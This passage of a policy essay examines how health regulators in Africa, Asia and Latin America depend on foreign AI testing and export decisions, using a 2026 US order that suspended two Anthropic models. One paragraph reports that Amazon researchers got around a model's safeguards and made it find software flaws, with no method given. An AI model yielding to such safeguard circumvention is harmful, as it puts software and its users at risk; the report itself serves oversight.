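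These powers could indirectly help regulators elsewhere. The Act requires model makers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. This information could help South African suppliers meet their regulator's documentation requirements. But a firm that sells only in South Africa cannot insist on getting it, and the Commission has no duty to consider how a recall would affect clinics there.

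The United States relies on early access to models. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes an early June executive order under which the federal government would examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary. The government looks for risks to US national security, so it has no particular reason to test how well a model handles questions about malaria or text in Portuguese.

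Washington can also influence other countries' testing. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but reversed the request in October. If Washington could do this to a close ally with a leading role in the network, Kenya could not count on better treatment.

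### The June order and who lost access

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while only a few trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity could use Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

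The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. It also explains that the order affected more people than its wording covered because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

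| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Still suspended | US government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Access restored |

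Users of Fable 5 in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa therefore lost access to it for 19 days, as did users in California. Nobody seems to have published figures for the three regions, and no hospital or health ministry there appears to have reported an interruption. Serious effects on care are unlikely, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a clinic to build on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

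In a commentary the next day, *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026), the Senegalese news site Senego called the two systems an AI forbidden to foreigners. That describes the order correctly, but Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. It fits Mythos 5 better, because the first organisations to regain access were American. Foreign users might fare worse next time, because a company that could verify nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and its American customers would have much less reason to complain.

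*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products at short notice. Hospitals that depend on those products could lose them just as suddenly. A health regulator cannot stop a foreign export order, but it can ask the maker of a clinical tool to name a second model and test it in advance on stored local cases. Without that test, a hurried replacement would expose patients to unchecked advice.

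The model behind a tool can also change in a less visible way. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Few medical questions would trigger that filter, but if companies apply the same design to biology, a question about a dangerous infection could go to a model that nobody tested for clinical use. Regulators that ask companies to lock a model's version should also ask about such rerouting.

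### Health regulators' networks as a pattern

Health regulators have shared work for much longer than AI testing institutes have. Brazil is a full member of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). South Africa is an affiliate, so it can follow the forum's work and contribute to some of it but has no part in decisions. The forum's documents are optional, and countries have adopted them so unevenly that they can place the same tool in very different risk classes.

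The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali under a treaty in force since November 2021, covers medical devices as well as medicines. National authorities can share the work of reviewing a product that goes through the agency, so the weaker partner learns the whole process. Kenya's institute saw only part of it in the joint tests.

In 2025, HealthAI, a Geneva-based non-profit, started a regulatory network for AI in health. Britain's medicines and devices regulator was the first to join. Members are meant to share early warnings about safety and information on how tools perform in use. A warning that a new model gives bad advice in Swahili about fever would be as useful in Dar es Salaam as in Nairobi, and sharing it would cost almost nothing.

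The testing institutes could fairly easily copy the agency's work sharing for models that anyone can download. Singapore published the chat test's prompts and software, and both models are open, which let Japan and Australia run their own versions of the test. Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili part if it had suitable computers, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record that its institute has its own computing power. Renting computers for a few days would be a modest expense for the network.

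The approach used in health regulation does not work for closed or unreleased models. A device regulator can demand a technical file because it can block the product's sale. Most testing institutes have no such power, and companies give them early access voluntarily or with encouragement from their own governments. The institutes would also need confidentiality agreements, like the one between the FDA and Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, before they could exchange findings on an unreleased model.

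### Shared tests

Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore's digital ministry, argues that countries with different regulations can still agree on how to evaluate AI and report incidents. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports his speech, in which he presented cooperation as a way to prevent reckless competition. Thigo expressed a similar view at the network's launch. A common test is cheaper than ten national ones, and its results are comparable. Dangerous capabilities are also much the same everywhere, so there is little reason for every country to measure whether a model can write malicious software.

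*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* raises the most serious objection, that access to a shared test does not give a country control over it. Kenya contributed fraud tasks to an evaluation whose scoring and analysis others had designed. A country in that position can find problems that the leaders already look for, but it cannot decide what else counts as a problem.

Supporters of shared tests can reply that the terms are open to change. Kenya's role grew within a few months, and the paper proposes workable conditions, such as giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one set of risks. Leaving the network would also mean fewer tests in Kiswahili. This reply is convincing for released models but weaker for unreleased ones, because the institutes cannot promise Kenya access that the companies or the US government may refuse.

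### Regional bodies

Thigo also supports an African approach. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports his view that discussions gained momentum when President William Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron held a session on AI safety at a summit in Nairobi. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini, a lower-middle-income country in southern Africa, has opened a standards centre meant to reduce dependence on outside assessments. Thigo's two positions are compatible, since a regional body could represent Africa in the shared tests. It could also pool the few specialists each country has and choose problems that matter locally, such as mobile money fraud.

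African testing bodies have little leverage over AI companies because no African law obliges a company to show them its next model. The EU can insist because it has a binding law and a market that companies don't want to lose. Regional agreements can also take years to reach every member, as the ASEAN device directive did, while a frontier model is out of date within months.

A regional body would not need anyone's permission to test models that are already on sale, which are the ones clinics use. It could run the same Swahili, Hausa and Portuguese questions on every major release, pool reports of clinical errors and publish the results. For addressing clinical harm, this would be more useful than taking part in pre-release tests. It would come too late for dangers that have to be caught before release, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous wherever it is available.

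### National control

Wayan Vota, who writes about technology for development, wants Africans to run AI models that nobody abroad can switch off. In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, published while Fable 5 was still offline, Vota (2026) describes AI that people download, adapt and install on a health or farm worker's phone, so that it "cannot be turned off by a directive in Washington". As the title suggests, Vota leaves room for borrowing foreign frontier models, but is concerned with what Africans will still have when those models become unavailable.

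Models that fit on a phone are small, and small models did badly in the Hausa test. The Llama model that answered harmful requests more often in Swahili than in English is also small. Models that run locally are hard to withdraw, because if researchers discovered a dangerous flaw, the government would have to reach every phone that has a copy.

The reply cites evidence from Brazil, where a small model that could search the national treatment guidelines beat much larger models answering from memory. A clinic may need a reliable way to find the right guideline more than it needs the most capable model. A downloaded model also stays the same until somebody replaces it, which is what regulators want when they ask companies to lock the version. These are good reasons to keep a tested local model as a fallback, at least in languages it handles well.

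National control protects much less against misuse and loss of control. A country that runs all its clinical software at home can still suffer when someone elsewhere uses a frontier model to attack its hospitals' computers, and its own testing would not have prevented the attack. It relies for protection on the countries where the models are made, which is the best reason for Kenya to stay in the network and for others to ask to join.
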